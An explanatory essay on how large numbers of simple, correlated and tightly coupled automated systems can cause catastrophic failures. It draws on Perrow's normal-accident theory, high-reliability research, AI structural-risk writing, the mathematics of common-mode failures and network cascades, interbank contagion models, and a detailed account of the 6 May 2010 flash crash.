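# Catastrophic harm from many weak automated systems deployed at scale and tightly connected

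## What does it mean for weak systems to cause a catastrophe?

Simple automated systems can do great damage when they run in large numbers, when they all behave alike, or when a fault in one passes quickly to the next. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, with automated trading programs selling into the falling market. In August 2012 a faulty order router, a program that passes share orders on to exchanges, cost the trading firm Knight Capital some 460 million dollars in under an hour. Small groups of swindlers have used automatic diallers, which do little more than ring numbers from a list and play a recording, to put the same bogus offer to millions of American households. A clerk could have carried out any one of these programs' actions by hand. The harm came from the number and speed of the actions and from what the programs had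 permission to do.

Several fields have studied failures of this kind, including the sociology of industrial accidents, safety engineering, finance and, more recently, AI policy. Each has its own vocabulary, so we first need a few shared terms.

### Basic terms

An individually weak system is an automated system that could not cause large harm acting once, alone and with ordinary permissions. The definition specifies ordinary permissions because a system's skill is separate from its authority, meaning the permissions and connections it has, such as the power to send orders or issue debts. Identical thermostats wired to a home boiler and a chemical reactor have the same minimal skill but different authority.

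Scale is the number of running copies multiplied by how often each one acts. Correlation is the tendency of systems to fail or act in the same way at the same time. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 copies of a program, each acting once a second, for a total of 3.6 million actions an hour. One action in a million goes wrong and costs 100 dollars. If the copies err independently, the firm loses about 360 dollars an hour and can budget for it. Now suppose the copies are so alike that they always err together, and that every action goes wrong during one hour in every million and none goes wrong the rest of the time. Each copy's average error rate and the firm's average hourly loss are unchanged, but the firm now loses 360 million dollars in a single hour about once every 114 years.

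Parts of a system are tightly coupled when the links between them are so fast and have so little slack that one part's failure reaches the next before anyone can step in. A factory that builds each morning with parts delivered that morning is tightly coupled to its suppliers, while a shop with a month's stock is loosely coupled to them. Tight coupling makes a cascade possible, in which each failure triggers further failures.

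A hazard is a possible harm. Safety engineers in the tradition of Nancy Leveson look for hazards in the state of a whole system, because an accident usually has several contributing causes and fixing one part may leave the danger in place. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this tradition to AI and criticises many current approaches for confusing safety with better functioning. (AUC is a common measure of a classifier's accuracy.) An aggregate hazard is a hazard that depends on how many systems run, how alike they are and how they are linked.

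To justify releasing a model, AI developers may write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument may rest on a capability ceiling, a claim that the model cannot perform tasks above some level of difficulty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, describes how this works for misuse. Developers test a model for dangerous capabilities, and if it lacks them, they conclude that it needs no special safeguards.

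### Normal accidents

The theory that writers most often apply to these failures comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Four things went wrong at the plant. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Over half of the core melted, and all of it might have if someone who had just arrived had not recognized the problem about two hours in.

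*Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's later encyclopedia entry on the theory, gives the general argument. Every part of a system that people build and run can fail, including the design, the equipment, the procedures and the operators, so designers add alarms, buffers and backups. Occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated, defeat the safeguards and confuse the people in charge. If the system has no slack to give those people time to work out what is going on, the failures cascade. Perrow called the result a system accident. It is "normal" in the sense that it follows from the way the system is put together, though it may be very rare.

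The argument turns on two variables. Interactive complexity is high where parts sit close together, share common connections, feed back on one another and reveal their condition only indirectly. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex in this sense, because a fault can jump between stages that look separate. On an assembly line, by contrast, a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, and Perrow called such systems linear. Coupling is tight where the process cannot wait, the steps must come in a fixed order, only one method works, and supplies and staff have little to spare. Crossing the two variables gives a chart with four cells, of which these are some of the examples:

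| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, welfare agencies |

A dam can fail disastrously, but engineers will understand the failure because it comes from a component giving way. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it survives them because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Only systems in the top right cell have both unexpected interactions and failures that spread quickly.

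Perrow gave two reasons why trying harder would not be enough to prevent accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems. First, extra warnings and safeguards add parts, which can create new kinds of accident. The publisher's summary of *Normal Accidents* cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown. Second, tight coupling calls for central control because there is no time to consult, while complexity calls for decisions by the people closest to the machinery, because only they can make sense of odd local failures. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both at once, and concluded that society should redesign some technologies, shrink others and abandon a few.

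The word "inevitable" can suggest more than the theory claims. According to *Accidents, Normal*, most accidents are preventable failures of single components, and the famous disasters that followed the book were preventable too. The Challenger space shuttle disaster, the gas leak at Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill all came from large, avoidable mistakes. A catastrophe also requires exposure as well as failure. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, but none met the other conditions for mass death, such as a nearby population with no warning. For automated systems, exposure depends on reach, which is the number of people or organisations a system affects.

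Perrow's theory doesn't depend on the parts having any skill. They can be as simple as valves, and four minor faults were enough to cause the accident at Three Mile Island. This makes the theory appealing to people worried about weak systems, but it doesn't fit their concern perfectly. Perrow had in mind single, physically connected installations, and he conceded that the wider world had turned out less tightly coupled than many had thought. When computers rolled over to the year 2000, there were many failures, including some in cash machines and power plants, but they stayed isolated. As Perrow acknowledged, this was due in large part to years of repair work beforehand, so the episode is weak evidence about what would have happened to an unprepared world. It does count against the assumption that many small faults at once will automatically combine into a large one.

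### The high-reliability reply

Beginning in the mid-1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, looked for organisations that would be expected to have had disasters but had not. They studied flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. Roberts reports in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that staff trained continuously, safety information travelled by several routes at once (the carriers used twenty different communication devices), and a second crew member watched over critical tasks. Decisions followed the hierarchy in routine work, but in an emergency whoever had the expertise made them, regardless of rank.

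That last finding answers Perrow most directly, since it describes organisations that alternate between being centralised and decentralised. It suggests the dilemma is a practical difficulty that some crews have learned to manage.

It is doubtful that the reply goes much further. Roberts admits that most of this research picks organisations already thought to be reliable, which makes it hard to tell whether their habits cause their record. Roberts also admits that the team studied subunits and not the larger organisations around them. Perrow, too, would expect most places to go years without a disaster, because system accidents are rare. *Accidents, Normal* reports, with evident approval, that the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces and found the high-reliability account inadequate.

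A different limit is probably more important for automated systems. Nearly everything the Berkeley group admired depends on attentive people who have at least a little time, such as a colleague watching, an expert stepping forward, or a manager intervening when something is about to go wrong. A program that sends thousands of orders a minute leaves very little time for any of this. Air traffic control is a better example here, because rules on aircraft separation and narrow routes loosened the coupling itself, which gave controllers time to use their skill.

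### How the idea entered writing on AI

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas brought Perrow's work into the discussion of AI governance. In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) argued that even narrow AI applications, built for one kind of task, often have the two dangerous properties Perrow identified. They are opaque and, like all software, contain bugs, averaging 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code by one estimate that Maas cites. They also act quickly, often on networks or against competitors. Because the systems are opaque, operators may not recognise near misses, and so cannot learn from them. Human supervision is a poor remedy where machines act too fast for the supervisor to follow, and people tend to approve what an automated system proposes out of habit.

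Maas allowed for exceptions, such as an algorithm that advises on prison sentences. It can be biased, but human institutions act on its output slowly enough that someone could, in principle, catch errors. Maas drew on the theory to propose reducing coupling or opacity, limiting a system's speed or autonomy outside its intended setting, and encouraging variety among deployed systems so that they do not all fail together. Maas called these suggestions largely speculative, and the case as a whole is an argument by analogy, without a detailed reconstruction of any AI accident. The list of accidents to which others had applied the theory even includes Challenger, which Perrow had excluded. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that anyone applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment should specify which interactions they mean.

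A year later, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that AI policy took too narrow a view of risk. At the time it sorted risks into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories, they objected, focus on the last step before the harm. They gave the example of the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so, on one disputed reading, helped to bring on the First World War, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this structural risk and compared it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

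Their test is counterfactual. A risk counts as misuse or accident if changing one person's behaviour would have removed most of the danger, and as structural if the danger would have stayed much the same. Shah and colleagues later adopted a similar test, defining structural risks as harms from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. They left these risks out of their plan because, they argued, each tends to need its own solution and often new norms or institutions, which a single developer is badly placed to supply.

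The counterfactual test is harder to apply than it looks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected the victim in time to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its rivals. The crash would probably not have happened if they had left the brake on, so by this test it was an accident. The structural view adds an explanation of why somebody was likely to turn the brake off.

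Not all aggregate hazards are structural, because *aggregate* describes what the size of a harm depends on, while *structural* describes who could have prevented it. The dialling frauds were misuse. Knight Capital's loss was an accident inside one firm, which that firm could have prevented. The 2010 crash is the closest of the three to a structural failure, because it involved many traders responding to one another.

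### Three meanings of "catastrophic"

Writers on AI risk use "catastrophic" for at least three things, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

The most familiar kind of catastrophe is a sudden large loss. Perrow's catastrophes, which kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas of land, are of this kind. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes another example, a hypothetical nationwide blackout that spreads from a mistake in an AI-run power grid. Tight coupling matters most here because it determines whether anyone can intervene before the loss is complete.

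Harm can also accumulate slowly, through events that are each small but add up to a large loss. Darius and colleagues give the example of social media, where they hold that ranking algorithms and shifts in opinion together steadily increase polarisation. Scale and correlation can produce this kind of loss with hardly any coupling, so it falls largely outside Perrow's theory. It also casts doubt on the exception that Maas made for sentencing algorithms. Slow institutions have time to catch a biased recommendation, but if they fail to, the same bias enters thousands of decisions. The size of the loss depends on what is counted. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes the sum of individual harms from a collective harm, such as the breakdown of an institution, which can exceed that sum.

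The third meaning is irreversible loss. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. By that standard, neither the 2010 crash nor Knight Capital's loss was close to a catastrophe. Both were large for the people affected, but markets recovered.

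How quickly a catastrophe happens and whether it is permanent are separate questions, although the literature has often conflated them. The philosopher Toby Ord described an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) disputes this, at least for AI. It defends an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken economic and political systems until a modest shock, which a healthier society would have absorbed, causes an irreversible collapse. The paper compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but may be serious in total. It shows that such a path is coherent but gives little idea of how likely it is, since its main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040 and it does not measure the threshold beyond which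 recovery fails.

### The question about capability ceilings

Much current work on AI safety tries to establish what a model can do. If a model cannot help to make a weapon or break into a protected network, its developer has good reason to think that one copy will not do those things. It is less clear what a million copies would do, or a few hundred that share a fault and have authority over money. Shah and colleagues remark in a footnote that merely automating existing human abilities and running them at much larger scales and speeds could produce results qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish.

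There are still reasons to expect a ceiling on each system's capability to help. A weak system cannot plan its way around a safeguard, and people can understand it and switch it off more easily. Perrow's point about the year 2000 also suggests that many faulty systems may only fail separately. But the cases at the start of this section count against a ceiling, because the programs involved had almost no capability to limit. Neither Perrow nor the high-reliability researchers set out to answer whether limiting what each system can do also limits what many of them can do together.

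## How can parts that each pass their tests fail together?

Perrow described how small faults combine. Simple arithmetic makes the same ideas more precise and shows which facts about a large fleet of systems we can't learn by testing just one.

### Rare faults at scale

The plainest case needs no links between systems at all. If many copies of a program are running, the harm to expect each day is:

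copies × actions per copy × failure rate × loss per failure

Suppose a program has a fault that occurs once in 10 million actions and costs $500 each time. One copy taking 1,000 actions a day will encounter the fault about once in 27 years. A firm running 10,000 copies will encounter it about once a day and lose about $180,000 a year.

Tests would probably miss this fault. A tester who ran the program a million times would have roughly a one in ten chance of seeing it. If all million runs succeeded, the tester could be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate was below about three in a million, which at the firm's scale still allows up to about 30 failures a day. The problem gets worse as the required reliability rises. In a NASA study, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot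 measure the failure rate of software on which lives depend.

The formula is also somewhat reassuring, because expected harm grows only in proportion to scale. This holds whether or not the copies fail at the same time, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But the worst day may be far worse than the average day, as in the earlier example of 1,000 copies that always err together.

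### Failures with a shared cause

If each of 10,000 copies of a system fails on one day in 1,000, and the failures are independent, about 10 fail each day, and the number is rarely much higher or lower. The chance that 100 or more fail on the same day is below one in 10^60, too small to need planning for.

Now suppose that a tenth of each copy's failure rate comes from a cause that hits every copy, such as a bad update or a date that the software can't handle. This is a common-mode failure. Reliability engineers call this split the beta-factor model, where beta is the shared part of the failure rate, here 10 percent. Each copy still fails on one day in 1,000. On an ordinary day about nine copies fail instead of ten, but on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, the whole fleet fails at once.

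Testing one copy gives a failure rate of one in 1,000 for both fleets. If a tester runs 1,000 copies side by side for ten days, about ten will fail, enough for a rough estimate of the ordinary failure rate. But the shared cause has only a one in 1,000 chance of turning up in those ten days. The tester has to wait for it or look for it directly by asking what all the copies have in common.

One way to express how much the sharing matters is to ask how many independent systems would be as unpredictable as the actual fleet. Let v be the variance of a single copy's daily result (1 if it fails, 0 if it doesn't), and let r be the correlation between any two copies. The variance of the total number of failures among N copies is the sum of N terms equal to v, one for each copy, and N(N−1) terms equal to rv, one for each ordered pair of different copies. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the fraction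 that fails:

v × (1 + (N−1)r) / N

For M independent copies the same quantity is simply v/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number of independent systems:

M = N / (1 + (N−1)r)

As N grows, M approaches 1/r. In the example, r is about 0.1 because two given copies fail together about a tenth as often as either one fails. The 10,000 copies therefore vary about as much as ten independent copies would, and adding another 10,000 would barely change that.

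| Copies running | Effective number, r = 0.01 | Effective number, r = 0.1 | Effective number, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 2.0 |

The effective number describes how widely the daily total varies. It doesn't determine how bad the worst day is, because r describes only pairs of copies. Ten independent copies would all fail together on one day in 10^30, while the fleet in the example does so on one day in 10,000. Estimating the risk of catastrophe requires knowing how often the whole fleet fails together, which r alone doesn't determine.

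If a program always responds to the same input in the same way, copies that receive identical inputs have an r of 1 and an effective number of 1. In practice copies receive different inputs, so r depends on how much those inputs have in common. They might include the same date, the same market price or a message sent to everyone.

The obvious remedy is to run different programs by different people. Engineers call this N-version programming: several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority answer wins. The Airbus A310 used two separate programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. The scheme pays off only if separately written programs fail independently, and Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, put that to the test. (The Knight here is the computer scientist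 John Knight, who has nothing to do with the trading firm.)

In one experiment, 27 students at two American universities wrote the same program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, and then in 1984 all of them ran on a million more. Six versions never failed, and every version succeeded on more than 99 percent of the cases. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two cases eight versions failed together.

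The shared faults came from students at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Four programmers assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. At least two forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places.

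The students were mostly inexperienced and the programs were short, and Knight and Leveson warned that other applications might turn out differently. They also didn't conclude that diversity is useless. When one program fails alone, the other 26 can cover for it, whereas 26 copies would fail the same way. But the experiment undermines the practice of multiplying small failure probabilities as though separately written programs failed independently. Language models from different companies also share mistakes. Butler and Finelli add that at very high reliability no experiment could justify assuming independence, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

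Where good records exist, engineers can measure how often parts fail together. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US nuclear regulator does this. When one motor-driven pump in a pair fails to start, the other fails from the same cause about 1 percent of the time, or about 3.5 percent if the cause is environmental, such as heat or debris. Both rates are much lower than the 10 percent in the fleet example, and at 1 percent that fleet would fail about once in 270 years. Copies of a program probably fail together more often than pumps do, because each pump wears out on its own, while the copies contain the same faults from the day they are installed.

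The nuclear records also show that shared failures can become rarer. Across the plants in the database, they fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues note that with so few events, the rate is becoming hard to estimate.

### Failures that trigger other failures

Copies with a shared cause fail side by side, without affecting one another. Now suppose that the failures form a cascade, and that each one triggers R others on average. One initial failure then leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the expected total is:

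1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1−R)

The expected size of the cascade is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. Raising R by only 10%, from 0.9 to 0.99, makes the expected cascade ten times as large.

Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. If the number of failures that each failure triggers varies at random in the simplest way (a Poisson distribution), then at an R of 0.9 about 41 percent of initial failures trigger no others, and the standard deviation of the cascade's size is about 30, three times the average. Years of small incidents are therefore to be expected even in a system capable of large ones.

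When R reaches 1, the sum no longer has a finite limit, and a cascade can continue until no parts are left to fail. Some cascades still die out early by chance, about 82 percent of them at an R of 1.1 and about 20 percent at an R of 2.

R depends on how many other parts rely on a given part and how much disturbance they can tolerate, so the same program may have an R of 0 on a test bench, where nothing depends on it, and an R of 1.1 in service.

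Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, worked out how cascades depend on the shape of the network. Each node in the model, which might represent a person, a firm or a power station, starts "off" and switches "on" once the fraction of its neighbours that are on reaches its threshold. With a threshold of 0.18, a node with five neighbours switches as soon as one of them does, because one fifth is 0.20, but a node with six neighbours does not, because one sixth is about 0.17. Watts called nodes that a single neighbour can switch on "vulnerable" and the others "stable".

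A single failure can spread through the whole network only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that stretches across it. Large cascades therefore happen only when nodes have enough links for a failure to spread, but not so many that hardly any nodes are vulnerable. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives a rough rule for the upper limit: large cascades are possible when the threshold is below one divided by the average number of links. By this rule, with a threshold of 0.2, large cascades are possible at an average of four links but not at ten.

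A safety record is most misleading at the upper edge of the window. Watts simulated networks of 1,000 nodes there, with an average of about six links per node, and switched on one node at a time. In 1,000 trials, one cascade took in essentially the entire network and the rest were tiny. Nothing about the shock that caused the large cascade distinguished it beforehand from the others.

That cascade could reach every node because stable nodes are stable only against one failed neighbour. Once the cluster of vulnerable nodes has failed, many of the others have two or three failed neighbours, and they fail too. All of these stable nodes would pass a test of how a part copes when one of its suppliers fails. Engineers would have to test combinations of failures, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of parts.

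Maas and others recommend variety among systems, and variety does reduce common-mode failure, but Watts found that its effect on cascades depends on what varies. When Watts gave the nodes varied thresholds with the same average, large cascades became possible over a wider range of networks, because some nodes now had low thresholds and could still be well connected. Varying the number of links made random shocks less dangerous, though a shock to one of the most connected nodes became disproportionately likely to spread. A diverse fleet may therefore be worse off than a uniform one if its weakest members are well connected.

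Many real systems also depend on systems of a different kind. Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this with two random networks in which each node depends on one partner in the other. When some nodes are removed at random from the first network, any node cut off from its network's main cluster stops working, and so does its partner. That breaks up the second network further, which disables more of the first, and so on until nothing else fails.

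A single random network keeps its main cluster as long as its surviving nodes have more than one link each on average, but two interdependent networks need about 2.46. If nodes start with four links on average, a single network can lose up to 75 percent of its nodes before that cluster disappears, while the interdependent pair can lose only about 39 percent.

A single network's main cluster shrinks gradually to nothing, but the interdependent pair still has nearly a third of its nodes working just before the threshold and none just after it. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) treats this abrupt collapse as the characteristic weakness of interdependent networks. Well-connected hubs protect a single network against random failure, but they stop helping in an interdependent pair because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

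Buldyrev and colleagues also simulated pairs of networks with 128,000 nodes each, with damage just past the threshold. With the same amount of damage, some runs ended with a large working cluster and others with complete fragmentation. In their theory, the number of working nodes stays almost constant for many rounds before it falls to zero, so someone watching partway through could easily conclude that the worst was over.

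In the model, every node has exactly one partner and no backup, and everything outside the main cluster stops at once. A real control centre with a battery would not fail in the first round. The 2.46 figure therefore shouldn't be applied to any actual grid. The general finding that mutual dependence can turn a gradual decline into a sudden one is probably more robust.

### Links that absorb shocks

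Links can spread damage, but they can also divide a loss into parts small enough that nothing fails. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) adapts Watts's method to banks that lend to one another. In its simulations, each bank has a fifth of its assets in loans to other banks and can lose 4 percent of its total assets before it fails. If a bank has lent equally to four others and one of them defaults without repaying anything, the bank loses 5 percent of its assets and fails. If it has lent the same total equally to ten others, it loses 2 percent and survives.

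Gai and Kapadia simulated networks of 1,000 banks. For each average number of links, they drew 1,000 random networks and wiped out the outside investments of one randomly chosen bank in each. They defined contagion as more than 5 percent of banks failing. Contagion was most likely, with a probability of about 0.8, when banks averaged between three and four links. Above eight links, it occurred in at most five cases in 1,000, but whenever it did, every bank failed. A bank with ten borrowers can absorb one default but not three, and once defaults are common enough for banks to face three, the extra links expose every bank.

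Gai and Kapadia, like Watts, describe such a system as "robust yet fragile." On average, the well-connected system is much safer. With 1,000 banks and a five in 1,000 chance that a shock causes total collapse, large episodes account for an average of only about five bank failures per shock. Whether the well-connected system is preferable depends on how much worse it is to lose all the banks once than to lose a few of them often. In the revised version, Gai and Kapadia (2010) concluded from the financial crisis that the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 should not have reassured anyone about its future.

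The size of the shock matters as well. In *Contagion in financial systems* (2017), which uses a different model of interbank debt, highly diversified systems do better than sparse ones under small shocks and worse under big ones. It isn't obvious which regime real banks are in. Gai and Kapadia cited an estimate of 15 links per institution, which would put real systems near or beyond the safe edge of the window. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson's *Solvency distress contagion risk* (2021), a Bank of England study, also found that contagion risk first rises and then falls as banks become more connected, but concluded that the sparse, uneven networks typical of real interbank lending are particularly prone to it.

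One limitation of Gai and Kapadia's simulation is that every bank is the same size and the links between banks are random. According to *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025), when a few banks have far more links than the rest, the system copes better with the failure of a randomly chosen bank but worse with the failure of the most connected one.

More links protect a bank because it lends less to each borrower. Gai and Kapadia note that if a bank's total exposure grew faster than its number of links, more links would mean more risk. They thought this implausible for banks, but software can easily come close to it. A firm that spreads its work over three interchangeable suppliers has divided its exposure, but if it relies on three suppliers for three different essential services, the failure of any one can halt it, and the other two can't make up for the loss.

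### What the models leave out

Nobody in these models repairs anything, changes their behaviour or steps in. In Watts's model, a node that switches on never switches off, and Gai and Kapadia keep every loan and balance sheet fixed while defaults spread. They justified this by arguing that banks in a crisis have little time to react. This reasoning is fair for tightly coupled systems but poor for most others.

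The omissions can also make the models too optimistic, because people sometimes adapt in ways that spread the trouble, such as selling assets when they see others selling. Gai and Kapadia included falling asset prices in one version of their model, which widened the range of networks where contagion was possible. In that version, prices fell only after a bank had failed. They acknowledged that prices would probably fall earlier in reality, and that the model therefore understated the effect.

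Evidence from real cascades is thin. Watts wrote in 2002 that there were too few data on the sizes of cascades to determine which pattern described which systems. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019), which compared the threshold model with records of how behaviour actually spreads, found cases where thresholds clearly mattered but the spread did not begin with one small shock and take off at once. The models show that individually sound parts can produce large failures, but they are much less useful for estimating how often this happens.

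Intervention is the easiest missing factor to add. If staff or automatic safeguards stop a share h of further failures, R falls to R × (1−h). A system with an R of 1.5 can have a system-wide cascade, but stopping half of the further failures lowers R to 0.75 and the expected cascade to four failures, including the first. How large h can be depends mostly on how tightly the parts are coupled.

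## What happened in the 2010 flash crash?

Watts and others had to assume how the parts of a network respond to one another, but there is better evidence for the crash of 6 May 2010 because the exchange where it began had recorded every trade. Staff from the two main American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it together. They published preliminary findings on 18 May 2010 and full findings on 30 September, both collected in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Later researchers have challenged parts of the staff's explanation, but most accept its sequence of events.

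### Futures, liquidity and market makers

A future is a contract to buy or sell something on a set date at a price agreed now. The E-mini, the future at the centre of the crash, tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Its holder gains or loses $50 for each point the index moves, so in May 2010 one contract was equivalent to roughly $55,000 of shares. Investors who own many shares often sell E-minis as a hedge, so that if prices fall, a profit on the futures offsets the loss on the shares.

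The E-mini trades only on an electronic platform run by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Traders post the prices at which they will buy or sell, and the exchange keeps the waiting orders in a list called the order book. Someone who wants to sell immediately takes the highest price a buyer has posted. If buyers want 500 contracts at that price and the seller has 2,000, the other 1,500 sell at lower prices. A market is liquid when it can absorb large orders without much change in price, and its depth is the number of waiting orders.

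Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so market makers buy from people who want to sell now, then resell a little later at a slightly higher price. They lose money if the price falls while they hold the contracts, so they hold few at a time. Some share markets require certain firms to keep quoting prices, but nobody in the E-mini market had that duty. The busiest intermediaries there were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second.

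Other traders, called arbitrageurs, link the E-mini to SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades on stock exchanges. When the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, they buy the E-mini and sell SPY until the prices meet. This gives E-mini sellers in Chicago access to buyers in New York, so it also carries selling pressure to New York.

### From 2:32 to 2:45

Share prices had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon there were fewer buyers than usual. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time a mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. It used an execution algorithm, a program that breaks a large order into many small ones. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

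The staff found that the same firm had previously sold 75,000 contracts in a single day. That time it combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price, time and volume, and the sale took more than five hours. On 6 May the program finished in about 20 minutes.

The rule treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. This is usually reasonable, but volume also includes trades between intermediaries who don't plan to keep the contracts. If they pass one contract among themselves ten times, volume rises by ten even though no lasting buyer has been added.

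This meant that the program's sales could trigger more of its own sales. Suppose each contract it sells changes hands k times over the following minute, counting the first sale. Each sale then adds k to the volume, and the program responds by selling 0.09 × k more contracts. This number corresponds to R, the average number of further failures that each failure triggers. If k is 5, R is 0.45, and each contract sold leads to about 1.8 sales by the program in total, counting the first. If k passes about 11, R exceeds 1 and the program's selling can grow without any outside cause. These values of k are hypothetical, but the calculation shows that the same code could be harmless in a calm market and dangerous in a frantic one.

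High-frequency traders, other intermediaries and arbitrageurs bought most of the first contracts. Shortly before 2:45, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts at whatever price was on offer to reduce their holdings. With few other buyers left, they traded largely with one another, which the staff called "hot potato" trading. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. All of that volume counted towards the selling program's 9 percent.

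Between 2:41 and 2:45:28 the broad market fell 5 to 6 percent. By then the E-mini order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number that morning. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts and still had 40,000 left to sell, nearly forty times as many as those buy orders covered.

### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 a CME safeguard called Stop Logic halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next order. Stop Logic interrupts this cascade by halting trading when the waiting stop orders would otherwise move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points. During the halt traders could still place, change or cancel orders. The exchange then reopened the market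 with an auction, as it does each morning. Prices steadied at once and soon began to rise.

The selling program kept running until about 2:51 and sold more contracts during the recovery than during the fall. This is good evidence that the amount of selling cannot explain the crash by itself, and that the lack of buyers mattered at least as much.

It is less certain how much the pause helped, because it did not restore normal trading. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined order books to the millisecond. Normally, buyers and sellers of SPY adjusted their orders within 7 or 8 milliseconds of a price change in the E-mini. After the pause this response vanished until about 2:55, and for around three minutes SPY traded the equivalent of at least five index points above the E-mini.

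Aldrich and colleagues also found that the public feed of SPY trades became increasingly delayed during the fall. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label the trades as late, and the recovery started almost immediately. They suggest that traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the prices on their screens, but they call this preliminary. The pause and the new labels came so close together that timing alone can't separate their effects.

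### The spread to individual shares

The pause applied only to the E-mini, and some of the worst prices came afterwards. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then were back at $39.51 at 2:50. At one point Apple's shares traded at almost $100,000 each.

Most trading firms had programs that stopped trading automatically when prices moved suspiciously fast, so that a person could check what was happening. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but the same price movements reached all the firms at once, so many of them stopped together while sell orders from ordinary investors kept arriving. Some of these orders were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices such as one cent or $100,000 that market makers post to satisfy a duty to quote and never expect anyone to accept.

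Pausing therefore had opposite effects in the two markets. A single exchange paused all trading in the E-mini. In shares, the market stayed open while individual firms paused, and most of those firms would otherwise have been buying. Their withdrawal was a common-mode failure caused by a safeguard, and a test of any one firm's program would have shown it working correctly.

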